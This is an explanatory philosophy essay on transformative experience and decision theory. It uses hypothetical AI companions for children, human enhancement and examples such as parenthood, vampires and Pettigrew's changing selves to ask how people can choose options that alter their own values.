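# Transformative Experience and the Choice of Technologies That Change Our Values

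## What transformative experience is and how technology comes into it

In philosophy, a transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it, and also changes what they care about. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, gave the term this meaning in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, the standard method is to estimate beforehand how good each option would be and take the best. Paul argued that people facing a transformative experience often cannot do this. The book is about individuals' choices, such as whether to have a child or enlist. But a society can face a similar choice when it adopts a technology that will change the standards by which people later judge that technology.

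Suppose a country has to decide whether AI companions may help raise its children. These are conversational programs with a steady character that a child talks to every day from about the age of three. They tell stories, settle quarrels and never get tired. Legislators can commission trials, read studies of vocabulary and sleep, and question the manufacturers, but two difficulties will remain. First, no adult in the country grew up with such a companion, so nobody knows what that childhood is like from the inside, or what it is like to be the parent of a child who confides in a companion first. Second, the people who judge the decision thirty years later will be the ones the companions helped to raise. If they think of a friend who is always available as normal, and of human friends as rather unreliable, they will probably approve of the decision, but today's parents might regard that approval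 as the harm.

### New knowledge and new values

The first difficulty concerns knowledge. An epistemically transformative experience teaches someone what it is like to have that experience, which they could not have learned any other way. One of Paul's examples is tasting durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats some of what a newcomer might hear about it, such as that it smells of dead rats or that people either love or despise it. The newcomer still has to taste the fruit to learn what it tastes like and how much they will like it.

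An experience has to be of a new kind to be epistemically transformative. Someone who has eaten apples knows well enough what to expect from the next one, even though they have never eaten that particular apple. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, explains that Paul needs this restriction because without it every mouthful, and every trivial decision about what to eat, would count as epistemically transformative.

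A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences, aims or values. It often, but not always, goes along with the other kind of change. Tasting durian, or hearing an unfamiliar birdsong (Randell's example), teaches someone something new but leaves their life as it was. Conversely, someone who gives up meat for good after reading an argument about animal suffering has changed a core value, and perhaps their circle of friends, without having a new kind of experience. Marcus Arvan, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), reports a related point from the philosopher R. A. Briggs that preferences can shift radically over time without a transformative experience causing it.

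Paul reserves the plain term "transformative experience" for experiences that both teach people what something is like and change what they want. A transformative choice is one in which at least one option leads to such an experience. Paul also thinks the two effects are connected in the central cases. Once people know what something is like, they can imagine situations that involve it, and what they discover by imagining them changes what they want.

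The best-known illustration is a thought experiment. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) has Dracula offer the reader a single chance to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted found the idea of drinking blood disgusting beforehand but is now delighted. He says that only a vampire can understand the value of being one, and he feels sure the reader will be happy too. Paul notes that his testimony may be unreliable because vampires have a reputation for manipulation and the bite itself may have twisted what they want. The second concern applies even if the friend is sincere. In another version, in *The Transformative Experience*, Paul has the vampires drink only from humanely farmed animals, which removes the most obvious moral objection. All the reader's friends and family have already converted and are urging the reader to do the same.

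Paul's real-life case is parenthood. Many people decide whether to have a child by comparing the life they have with the life they would have as a parent. Paul claims that someone who has never had a child cannot fill in the second half of the comparison, because they don't know what it is like to care about this particular child more than about themselves. Paul does not suggest that the unknown experience is wonderful. Some parents get roughly what they expected. Others find that the balance of joy and difficulty does not suit them. Still others are surprised, but becoming a parent changes them so that they welcome what they got. This last group matters most for thinking about technology, because the experience itself helped produce their approval.

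How many parents go through this is partly an empirical question. Pereira (2025), in *Transformative Experiences*, points out that no candidate experience is certain to transform everyone who has it. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a collaborator, Xie, survey expecting parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they learned something profound that they could not have learned any other way. Some philosophers doubt that parenthood is so hard to understand in advance, since people can learn a lot about it from babysitting or having younger siblings.

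### What the calculation needs

The standard method of choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out Paul's version in four steps. The chooser assigns a value to each possible outcome of one option, estimates how probable each outcome is, then multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the products. The chooser then repeats this for every other option and picks the option with the highest total.

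The worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* is a $100 bet on the Kansas City Chiefs to win the Super Bowl. The chance of winning is 50%, and a win brings in $105 on top of the stake:

0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50

Not betting is worth 0, so betting is the better choice under the rule. A more cautious person might instead choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which means keeping the $100. Switching rules does not help with a transformative choice, though, because a person using the cautious rule also needs to know how bad the outcomes are.

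When outcomes are sums of money, their values are already given. In the choices Paul has in mind, the relevant value is subjective value, the value of an outcome to the person who lives it, which depends on what it is like. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, stresses that this includes the beliefs, emotions and desires bound up in an experience as well as pleasure and pain. Bykvist also notes that Paul deliberately leaves out a lot, including moral reasons and objective goods. Someone could rationally refuse to become a vampire because vampires kill people. Paul's argument is about someone who wants to decide by what the life would be like. On Paul's account, that person has to imagine the outcome in order to value it, and cannot reliably imagine a kind of experience they have never had. The procedure therefore fails at its first step, assigning values,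 and good statistics about the probabilities do not fix this.

Changed values make a separate problem, and it would remain even if everyone knew exactly what life with the technology was like. Take the companions again, with invented figures. Say there is a 60% chance that children come to prefer their companion to any human confidant, and a 40% chance that they treat it as a toy and drop it by the age of ten. Keeping companions out scores 0. Parents judging by their present values give the first outcome −50 and the second +20:

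0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 20 = −22

The generation that grows up with companions gives the first outcome +40 and agrees about the second:

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32

The probabilities are the same and the recommendations are opposite. This does not depend on comparing the parents' scale with their children's, since each total only has to fall above or below its own zero. The formula shows how to combine values once someone has supplied them. It contains no rule for deciding whose values to supply. (The first difficulty is still present here as well: the −50 comes from people who have never lived that life.)

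The list of outcomes may also be too short. Villiger mentions a suggestion that transformative choices belong to a wider problem that decision theorists call awareness growth, in which people discover possibilities they had not considered. This seems likely to be a large part of the difficulty with a technology that stays in the nursery for decades, and assigning probabilities to the two outcomes above would not reveal it.

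### Preferences, values, norms

When judging technologies, it helps to define "values" more strictly than in ordinary speech, where the word can mean almost anything a person likes. A preference ranks one thing above another, such as a quiet evening over a party or one school over another. A value is a standard by which someone judges options, and it can also apply to their own preferences.

A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs, and he did not want to become like them. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had foreseen, and was happy. His preferences changed, as he had predicted, but he also stopped disapproving of having such preferences. Ullmann-Margalit declines to say whether he chose rightly, and wonders instead who is asking that question, who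 is answering it and on whose behalf.

Social norms are rules that members of a group expect each other to follow and enforce with praise, blame or exclusion. They can change while private values stay the same. If nearly every family at a nursery has a companion, a mother who refuses one may seem odd to the other parents, even though half of them share her misgivings and have never told each other. Someone who inferred from the number of companions that the parents had come to value them would be partly wrong.

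Technomoral change is change in moral values, norms or concepts to which technology contributes. The mechanical ventilator is an example. For most of history, breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, so there was little need to ask which of these losses constituted death. Ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and from the late 1960s doctors and legislators in many countries came to count such patients as dead. Transplant surgery, law and much argument also contributed to this change. Most people who now accept the newer concept did not go through anything transformative, because they were born later and learned it as the ordinary one.

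### Where the idea came from

Paul's account has two main precursors. One is the philosopher David Lewis's work on what experience teaches, which began as a talk in Melbourne in 1981. Lewis was answering an argument by Frank Jackson, who later illustrated it with Mary, a colour scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she seems to learn something, so Jackson concluded that physics leaves some facts out.

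Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, poses the same puzzle using Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. He argues that the first taste gives a person new abilities rather than a missing fact. The person can now recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict their own reactions, such as whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis compares a person to a machine that stores descriptions and also makes templates from patterns someone shows it. The machine cannot make a template from even a full description of a pattern. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, develops the view at length. Paul's chooser lacks the abilities to imagine and predict that Lewis describes.

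The other precursor is Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who compared decision theory to Newtonian physics because both work for middle-sized cases and fail at the extremes. The small extreme is a choice between identical things, where no reason favours either, and the big extreme is a decision that transforms the person who makes it. *Opting*, her mid-1980s essay that the 2006 paper builds on, describes such a decision as exchanging one "rationality base" for another. Someone's beliefs and desires are the basis for judging what it is rational for them to do, and a big decision replaces that basis with one they cannot yet know. Ullmann-Margalit distinguished deliberate decisions of this sort from conversion and drifting. She also excluded decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to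 go to war, so her account does not cover a vote on AI companions.

Other philosophers had touched on the subject before 2014, including Henry Sidgwick more than a century earlier. Villiger credits Paul with connecting the change in knowledge to the change in the person and arguing that together they pose a distinctive puzzle for rational choice. The idea then spread to the study of religion, education and above all medicine, where ethicists now debate whether patients can give informed consent to psychedelic therapy if it may change the values with which they consented. Paul's next book discusses the fear of mental corruption, among other topics, according to *L.A. Paul* (Ferriss, 2025).

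Technology has been part of the discussion of transformative experience from the start. Paul's 2014 book includes a microchip that gives its user an entirely new sense, a simple case of human enhancement. It also covers cochlear implants, devices that give some deaf people a form of hearing. Bykvist discusses the hardest version, in which deaf parents must decide about an implant for their deaf child. The child, not the parents, undergoes the change and will look back on the parents' decision from a life that decision shaped. This is close to the case of the companions, except that it involves one family instead of a country.

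AI has a smaller place in this literature. The Open Encyclopedia's entry mentions it only at the end, remarking that dealing with disembodied artificial agents makes it more pressing to know how far knowledge depends on having a body. AI companions also differ from implants in a more practical way, because a child who wonders whether companions are good for children can ask one.

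## Whether an experience can be judged before it is had

The parents who gave −50 to a childhood spent confiding in AI companions had not experienced one themselves. In Paul's view, when an experience is of a new kind, people who choose by what it would be like have no rational basis for even a rough figure. A less strict view could treat the parents' figure as a rough guess that better studies would improve.

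Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues for this from the choice to have a first child. The argument has four premises:

1. To choose rationally, a person has to give at least an approximate value to each important outcome.
2. For someone who is choosing by what their life would be like, the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to live it.
3. If the experience is of a new kind, the person cannot know beforehand what it is like.
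4. Someone who does not know what an outcome is like cannot rationally give it a value.

It follows that nobody can rationally choose or refuse such an experience on this basis. People who stay childless because of how they imagine parenthood are therefore no more rational than people who have children because of how they imagine it. Paul would attribute it to luck if what they imagined turned out to be accurate.

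Mary, in her black-and-white room, does not know what red looks like, so she also cannot tell whether seeing it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

### Reasons that do not depend on what it is like

Not everyone accepts that people must assign values to outcomes before they can choose rationally. Villiger points out that economists commonly use a theory in which values merely summarise a person's preferences. On that theory, a decision to have a child is rational as long as the person's preferences are consistent, and Paul's problem does not arise. But the theory is little help to a couple or a parliamentary committee still trying to form a preference.

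Paul's argument is limited more by its restriction to choices based on what life would be like. In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy imagines one of the last two members of a dying culture, who feels obliged to keep it going and does not much care what parenthood feels like. Paul accepts that such a person can choose rationally but doubts that people usually decide this way. Paul also warns that the unknown part of the outcome could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else.

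A bad enough starting point can also make it rational to choose an experience that can't be judged in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McKinnon's argument that gender transition can be a rational choice for someone with severe depression who is at risk of suicide, even if they don't know what life after transition will be like, because they know how terrible the alternative is. By the same reasoning, a brain implant is easier to justify for a severely ill patient than for a healthy person who wants a better memory.

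### Similar experiences and imagination

Few people know as little about parenthood before having a child as Mary knows about colour. Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives someone at least some evidence of what it is like. Krishnamurthy imagines Mary in a pink room. If Mary enjoys pink, she has some reason to expect that she will enjoy red. On this view, having a child consists of experiences such as caring for someone, playing with them and being angry at them, which most adults have had with somebody. Sharadin (2015) likewise argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational decision. New parents usually lose sleep and have less money, and many childless people, such as the philosophy graduate students mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia, know what both are like.

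Paul replies that looking after other people's children differs in kind from having one's own. A babysitter does not go through the hormonal changes of pregnancy and birth, for instance. Krishnamurthy answers that this reasoning would also stop us from judging in advance what it is like to eat chocolate ice cream, since nobody has eaten it on this particular day in this particular mood. Paul's restriction to new kinds of experience excludes the ice cream case, but the argument then depends largely on what counts as a new kind, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

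Paul gives Harman a different answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Someone with enough similar experience may have known beforehand what parenthood is like, but then becoming a parent was not transformative for them. This reply preserves the argument but means it applies to fewer people, perhaps far fewer.

Amy Kind, a philosopher who works on imagination, thinks familiar and transformative experiences differ only in degree. A person who can imagine babysitting for an evening can build up in steps to imagining parenthood, and someone with a good imagination will get further. Nomy Arpaly thinks people fail to imagine unfamiliar experiences because they miss details. Few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, but anyone can see this once somebody points it out. Both proposals have difficulty with a new sense,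 such as sight for someone born blind, because that person has no similar experience to start from.

Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than about familiar ones. This is in some tension with Paul's view if she takes imagination to fail especially in transformative cases. But it doesn't show that people forecast either kind of outcome well, since both sets of forecasts could be equally poor.

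### The mystery box

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a person who cannot imagine an experience at all can still estimate how good it would be. They describe a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", where customers have an experience that almost none of them can have had before. Thousands have gone in, every one of them says they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but it is reasonable for her to go in, expecting to like it. Testimony works for bad experiences too, since people who have never been tortured know enough to turn down a couple of dollars to undergo it.

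Knowing what an experience is like is different from knowing how good it is, since two people can taste the same sugar and value the taste differently. A person can have evidence of how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Behaviour is one source of such evidence. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but a dog that races along a beach after a seagull, wagging its tail, is plainly enjoying itself.

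Paul replies that knowing Vegemite will taste either delicious or disgusting is not enough, because someone who has never tasted it cannot tell how delicious or how disgusting it will be. This seems to underrate what people can report. A traveller can say that durian was better than any mango they have eaten, or that they would cross the city for it, and a listener who knows mangoes can put a rough value on the experience.

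Paul has conceded that testimony can sometimes tell people how to value an experience they have not had. In the 2015 paper, Paul allows that if a perfect physical duplicate of someone had a child, the duplicate could tell that person what values to assign, though probably not what parenthood is like, but dismisses the case as science fiction. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul also agreed, in personal communication, that people can rationally rely on testimony about the Mystery Closet. The fourth premise is therefore false as stated, since a person can sometimes value an outcome without knowing what it is like. The remaining questions are how far witnesses agree and how closely they resemble the person asking.

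### Whose reports apply to whom

Paul considers whether someone deciding whether to have children could ignore their own feelings and choose by statistics, picking the option that leaves most people better off than the alternative would have. The evidence is mixed. Surveys that Paul cites found no group of parents, by income, education, gender or marital status, reporting higher emotional well-being than non-parents. A 2013 study found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Even good surveys could not settle whether people are better off for having children, because nobody can observe how the same people would have fared had they chosen otherwise.

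Dougherty and colleagues regard this as ordinary messy evidence. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to put a number on the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, even though the example involves no transformative experience. Some philosophers think we should respond to such evidence with a range of probabilities.

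The philosopher Sarah Moss adds a difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia explains with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers describe giving birth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural (a pain-relieving injection) do. A woman who is going to decline one does not know that her chance is 50%, and neither does a woman who has not decided. On Moss's view, people know their own odds only if they can rule out belonging to another group, or reference class, with different odds. With a transformative experience, it may be far from obvious which traits put a person in a different reference class.

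Moss is talking about knowledge, though, and a calculation of expected value needs only reasonable probabilities. Say that one mother in five declines the epidural. Then 60% of the others must have found the birth miraculous:

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.50

A woman who thinks she has a one-in-five chance of declining the epidural can do the same calculation and get 50% after all. She can do it because someone noticed that the epidural matters and counted the mothers in each group. The method fails when the witnesses differ from her in some unmeasured way that may matter.

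### Choosing by one's own valuation

Paul also objects to relying on testimony for a reason that would apply even if the statistics were perfect. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but stays childless purely because of evidence that she will be better off. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own feelings play no part in her decision. On Paul's account, an important personal choice is authentic only if the person judges the value of the outcomes for themselves, by imagining them. Villiger notes that even someone who miraculously knew the correct value without imagining the outcome would not be choosing authentically in this sense. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul similarly describes people facing these decisions as having no internal guide.

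Dougherty and colleagues think Paul conflates two ways a choice can be first-personal. It can aim at what the chooser wants, or it can rely on the chooser's own imagination. Authenticity plausibly requires the first, but they see no reason to think it requires the second. Someone who enters the Mystery Closet is still trying to satisfy their own preferences, using other customers as evidence. On this reading, Sally has simply learned something about what would make her happy.

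This seems right as long as the chooser's values stay the same. A diner who orders what a friend with similar tastes recommends has not handed the choice over to the friend. Paul's worry has more force when the experience has changed what the witnesses want. If Sally's friends are happy as parents because parenthood gave them new priorities, they can tell her how satisfied she would be afterwards, but not how good that life is by the standards she has now. Dougherty and colleagues agree that standard decision theory has no ready answer to this, although they see it as a separate and familiar problem. (Paul's own way out is to choose for the sake of discovering what the new life is like.)

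### Technologies that alter the mind

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's argument to human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. They focus mainly on radical changes, such as a huge increase in intelligence or empathy, or several minds joined through brain interfaces. They argue from three premises. The first is that a choice is rational only if the person takes enough relevant information into account. The second is that, by definition, nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience before choosing it. The third is that some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them. They conclude that it can be impossible in principle to choose some enhancements rationally.

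To show what counts as enough information, Lyreskog and McKeown describe a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible must pick one of two closed boxes. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, and the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud noise. These details don't help the contestant choose until the host mentions that the purple box always holds the bigger prize.

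The game show example counts against Lyreskog and McKeown's claim about transformative experiences. The contestant learns from the host's remark which box to pick without seeing inside either, much as Mary learns about the Mystery Closet. The definition of an epistemically transformative experience leaves open whether people can find out beforehand that it is worth having. Lyreskog and McKeown therefore need to show that there is no equivalent of the host's remark for radical enhancement.

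Researchers have interviewed many people about losing a limb, but nobody has ever had an IQ of 500, so there are no data on what extreme cognitive enhancement is like. Lyreskog and McKeown compare this with the position of the first astronauts, who had no earlier reports to read. Later crews could read about the Overview Effect, a feeling of awe and of connection with humanity as a whole that many people describe after seeing the Earth from space. The reports are mixed, however. Buzz Aldrin came home from the Moon with no sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. Lyreskog and McKeown think the view still transforms new astronauts who have read the reports. They are probably right, but those astronauts can at least estimate whether they will be glad they went.

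Unlike Paul, Lyreskog and McKeown think a person can rationally refuse a transformative enhancement, because they would keep a life they already know. But knowing how good that life is does not show that it is better than the enhanced one. Lyreskog and McKeown do not want to ban transformative enhancements, since people are free to make other transformative choices, such as having children. They suggest organised support for people making the decision, similar to the groups that exist for family planning.

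Other researchers have asked people to imagine an enhanced life. Tubig and Klein's *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (2024) reports early findings from interviews about neurostimulation, which uses electrical current to alter brain activity. The interviewees were people at risk of dementia who had a close relative with the condition, not patients with brain implants. They watched short videos about hypothetical devices, including an implant that would let its user remember a long grocery list without writing it down. They could usually discuss the ethics of enhancement in general, but some struggled to say how they would experience it themselves. One liked the idea of regaining the abilities they had at 20 but did not know what it would be like to go beyond that.

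Tubig and Klein consider two explanations. The videos may have left out too much, and if so, better descriptions would help, or cognitive enhancement may be transformative, and then no description would be enough. They take the second possibility seriously, and the remark about being 20 fits it, because that person could picture a level of cognitive ability they had once had but nothing above it. But the interviews do not show which explanation is right, because people also find things hard to imagine when they have never had a reason to think about them. A study that gave some participants much richer descriptions than others would be a better test.

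The relatives can still offer useful reports. They have heard someone call a ball a "circle" or get stuck on a simple word halfway through a story, and seen the embarrassment that follows. Tubig and Klein argue that this gives them unusual insight into how people rely on memory and language in daily life. That insight should help them judge an implant that restores those abilities, but they have no experience of living with a better memory than everyone around them has.

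A few people do have something like that experience. Tubig and Klein quote a woman known as AJ, who has an extraordinary memory for the events of her own life. She compares it to a film that never stops, and she finds it a burden. A memory implant might work quite differently, but anyone thinking of buying one would want to hear from her. Patients who already have brain stimulators, for Parkinson's disease for example, could describe any changes they notice in their thinking. However, they would mostly be comparing treatment with illness, which is not the comparison a healthy buyer has to make.

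### Nobody to ask

Prospective parents can ask almost anyone over 40 what having children is like, and they can look for people like themselves, as Krishnamurthy recommends. The first person to use a technology that alters the mind has no reports to collect and nobody to watch, like Mary at the funfair if she were the closet's first customer. That person can judge only from similar experiences, and the more radical the change, the less similar those experiences are.

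Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a volunteer would value a good result at +10 and a bad one at −10. With so little to go on, the volunteer can say only that the chance of a good result is somewhere between 10% and 90%. The lowest and highest expected values are then:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

If refusing is worth 0, the calculation does not favour either option. If reports from several hundred similar users then narrow the chance to between 60% and 80%, the expected value is between 2 and 6, and the volunteer should accept. Parents' reports also exist, though they are messier. Paul's argument is therefore much stronger for first adopters than for the prospective parents it was about, although it now rests more on missing evidence than on the nature of experience.

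The second wave of users will have reports from the first, but will face Moss's problem of the reference class. The first people to volunteer for a brain implant, for example, are likely to be more adventurous or more desperate than most, and nobody will know how much that affected their results.

Reports from people who grew up with AI companions will also take a long time to arrive. The first children to have them from the age of three will need some 20 years to grow up and describe the experience, and perhaps another ten before many of them have children of their own to compare with. By then, manufacturers will have replaced the programs many times, so the reports will describe companions that parents can no longer buy.

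## Choosing when the choice will change one's own values

Even if the reports on AI companions arrived in time and told parents exactly what the new kind of childhood was like, parents would still have to decide whose values to judge it by. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, treat this as a separate problem from ignorance and ask whether only the preferences people have beforehand should count. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem within a single person's life.

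The best-known case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit a great deal of land. He means to give it to the peasants but fears he may have lost his ideals by then. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

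The story does not depend on the man's ignorance. He comes from an aristocratic family, so he has a fair idea of how landowners live. He can believe that his older self would enjoy the estate and still not want that older self to have a say.

### Present values

The Russian chooses by his current values, and decision theorists usually assume that everyone does. Villiger cites Isaacs, who argues that standard decision theory is based only on current preferences, and that a transformative choice is therefore just a choice made under a lot of uncertainty.

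Pettigrew (2018) describes a similar case in a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published the following year. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision later. He likes the idea now, but he knows that when he retires he will want the money for something else. In the published version, he will want to commission portraits of himself and his pets. Most readers will probably side with the younger Fernando.

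Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes the reverse case. Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. If her present values decide the matter, she should bind herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to the retired Fernanda, whose values are morally better. Together, the two cases suggest that people side with the Russian because they admire his ideals, not because he holds them first. People would have much less sympathy for a young landowner who foresaw becoming a socialist and bound himself not to give away his estate.

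A defender of present values can reply that those values already include some concern for one's later self. Pettigrew, who credits Sarah Moss with pressing this point, answers by distinguishing the values a person has at a particular time from the values they should use to make a decision. The values used to decide may draw on those the person has at several periods of life, and the problem is to say how. This distinction seems right, because Fernanda may care about what she will want at 70 and still need to decide how much that should count against what she wants today.

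### Later values

People often justify a big decision by saying they will be glad they made it. They rely on after-the-fact approval, the judgement they will make with their later values.

Choosing by one's future values can lead to a very bad choice, as Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows. She wants a baby and has to decide whether to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus that will very probably cause a child conceived now to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, the virus will be gone and the child will not face this risk. But if she conceives now, she will most likely come to love that child so much that she would not exchange them for any other, including the healthy child she could have had. She can truthfully say that she will be glad she did not wait, but almost nobody would accept this as a reason not to wait.

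Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that changes in what people want can be short-lived. Someone who opens a social media app to check one message may want, two minutes later, to stay for half an hour. It would be odd to judge whether they should have opened the app by that later preference.

Sometimes choosing by one's later values gives no stable answer. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines someone deciding whether to marry who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single.

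Bykvist's solution is to ignore what people think of lives they are not leading. Bykvist holds that what counts is how someone feels about a life while actually leading it. Some invented figures show how this could settle the matter:

| | Value of being married | Value of being single |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | 5 | 7 |
| If they stay single | 6 | 3 |

The 7 and the 6 don't count, because each is an opinion about a life the person is not leading. That leaves 5 for marriage and 3 for single life, so the person should marry, even though they will then think single life would have been better.

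On a simple reading, though, this proposal makes it too easy to change one's values. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only a little more than making her own decisions, so she values the conservation job at 5 and police work at 3. But police training would make her value conformity much more, and she would then value police work at 10. If each job counts only at the value she would give it while doing it, she should join the police, however much her values would have to change. Pettigrew objects that a person who would accept any change of values, as long as the new ones were easier to satisfy, can hardly be said to value anything now.

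A version that scores each moment separately does even worse. Pettigrew's Chinara badly wants to have written a novel, but she doesn't care for writing, and she knows she will lose interest in the achievement once she finishes the book. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it. Yet it does not seem irrational for her to spend years working towards something she values throughout them. Bykvist can avoid this result by asking how Chinara feels, while writing, about the whole life that contains the book.

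According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, R. A. Briggs instead gives priority to a person's actual preferences over those they would have had if they had chosen differently, but does not favour present preferences over future ones. If Aneri joins the police, her preferences before and after the training both count, but the ones she would have had as a conservation officer do not. This is fairer to her present self than a rule that counts only her preferences as a police officer. But her choice determines which later preferences she will actually have, so she cannot simply check them beforehand. She also needs to know how much her earlier preferences should count when they conflict with the later ones.

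### Values that do not change

Another approach is to look for something the earlier and later selves both value. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a friend asks on Monday which ice cream to deliver on Friday. Pettigrew prefers lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate at the end, and should obviously ask for chocolate. Pettigrew values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only its source changes. Pettigrew's brother joked about this when told he might learn to like broccoli, saying he didn't want to like it because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it.

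A shared value of this kind is harder to find for Aneri. Saying that she always wants to have whatever she approves of at the time takes us back to the rule that sends her to the police however much she has to change. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, had already noted that a person's idea of the good at one time may radically conflict with their idea of it at another. The Russian and his older self may share minor preferences, such as a taste for ice cream, but these would not help them decide what to do with the land.

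People can also have stable views about what they would like to value. In Pettigrew's example, Giang cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about fun, as his friend Gail does, so he has a good reason to spend more time with her. On Pettigrew's reading, Ullmann-Margalit's paper on big decisions comes close to this solution. But wishes about one's own values can change along with the values. A childless man may be happy to be someone who doesn't want children, then become a father and be equally happy to be someone who does. A more ambitious attempt to find something stable is to consult his idealised values, those he would hold after fuller information and better reflection.

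Even if the two selves agree on which life is better, that may not settle the choice. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns of incoherence if preferences determine what is better for a person while desires determine what is good for them. A man might prefer single life whether he married or not. As a husband he would like both lives, but like single life more. As a bachelor he would dislike both, but dislike marriage more. Both selves rank single life higher, so by his preferences it is better for him. Yet following that shared ranking would give him a life he would dislike while living it, when he would have liked married life once married.

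### Giving each self a weight

If neither self should simply win, and what they share is not enough, the remaining option is aggregation, in which each self's valuation gets a weight. Pettigrew had been trying for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, and worked out this approach in detail. It treats a person's past, present and possible future selves rather like members of a group that has to make a joint decision. The calculation goes as follows:

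1. List the ways each option could turn out, including what the person would value at each stage of life.
2. Use present beliefs to give each of these possible futures a probability, on the assumption that the person takes that option.
3. Record how much each self in that future values it, using one scale for all of them.
4. Multiply each self's figure by its weight and add up the results. The weights within a possible future must sum to 1.
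5. Use these totals to work out each option's expected value in the usual way, and choose the option with the highest.

Pettigrew combines the values of a person's different selves in this way, but not their beliefs. All of the selves want true beliefs, so none of them can complain if the person uses the best evidence available now. But a later self could complain if the present self decided everything by its own values.

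Take a woman who is deciding whether to adopt a child, with invented figures. She now values adopting at 40 and declining at 60. If she adopts, she will come to value having done so at 90. If she declines, her values will stay as they are, and she will still value declining at 60. Her past selves get no weight. Call the weight of her present self *w*, so that her later self gets 1 − *w*:

Adopting: 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 50*w*

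Declining: 60*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60

She should adopt if *w*, the weight she gives her present self, is below 0.6. If she weights the two selves equally, adopting scores 65 and she should adopt, but if she gives her present self a weight of 0.7, adopting scores 55 and she should not. The same calculation with Pettigrew's figures implies that Aneri should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

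The woman's total for adopting includes only selves who would exist if she adopted, as Briggs would want, so it leaves out what she would think of adoption if she had declined it.

So far she has been certain how her values will change. Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance that adopting will change them as described, and a 30% chance that she will go on valuing it at 40. Then adopting is worth:

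0.7 × (90 − 50*w*) + 0.3 × 40 = 75 − 35*w*

Now it beats declining only if *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights it scores 57.5, so her uncertainty about her future values has changed the recommendation to declining.

Pettigrew combines the selves' values, and not their final verdicts, because people can agree on a verdict for conflicting reasons. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which both of them value at 0. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and a political drama set in the city at −5. Noni's values are the other way round. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind of film they like, so each expects to value the outing at:

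0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

Both therefore want to go. But the average of their values is −1 whichever film it turns out to be, so by that measure they should stay at home.

The example also shows a weakness in the method. If we describe the outing as "seeing *Washington*", each of them values it at 1, so the average is 1 and they should go, but if we distinguish the two possible films, they should stay at home. Matthias Hild showed that averaging can go wrong in this way, and Pettigrew accepts that his own method has this problem. He answers that people must describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of their past, present or possible selves cares about. This is hard to do in a transformative choice, because people may not yet know what they will come to care about.

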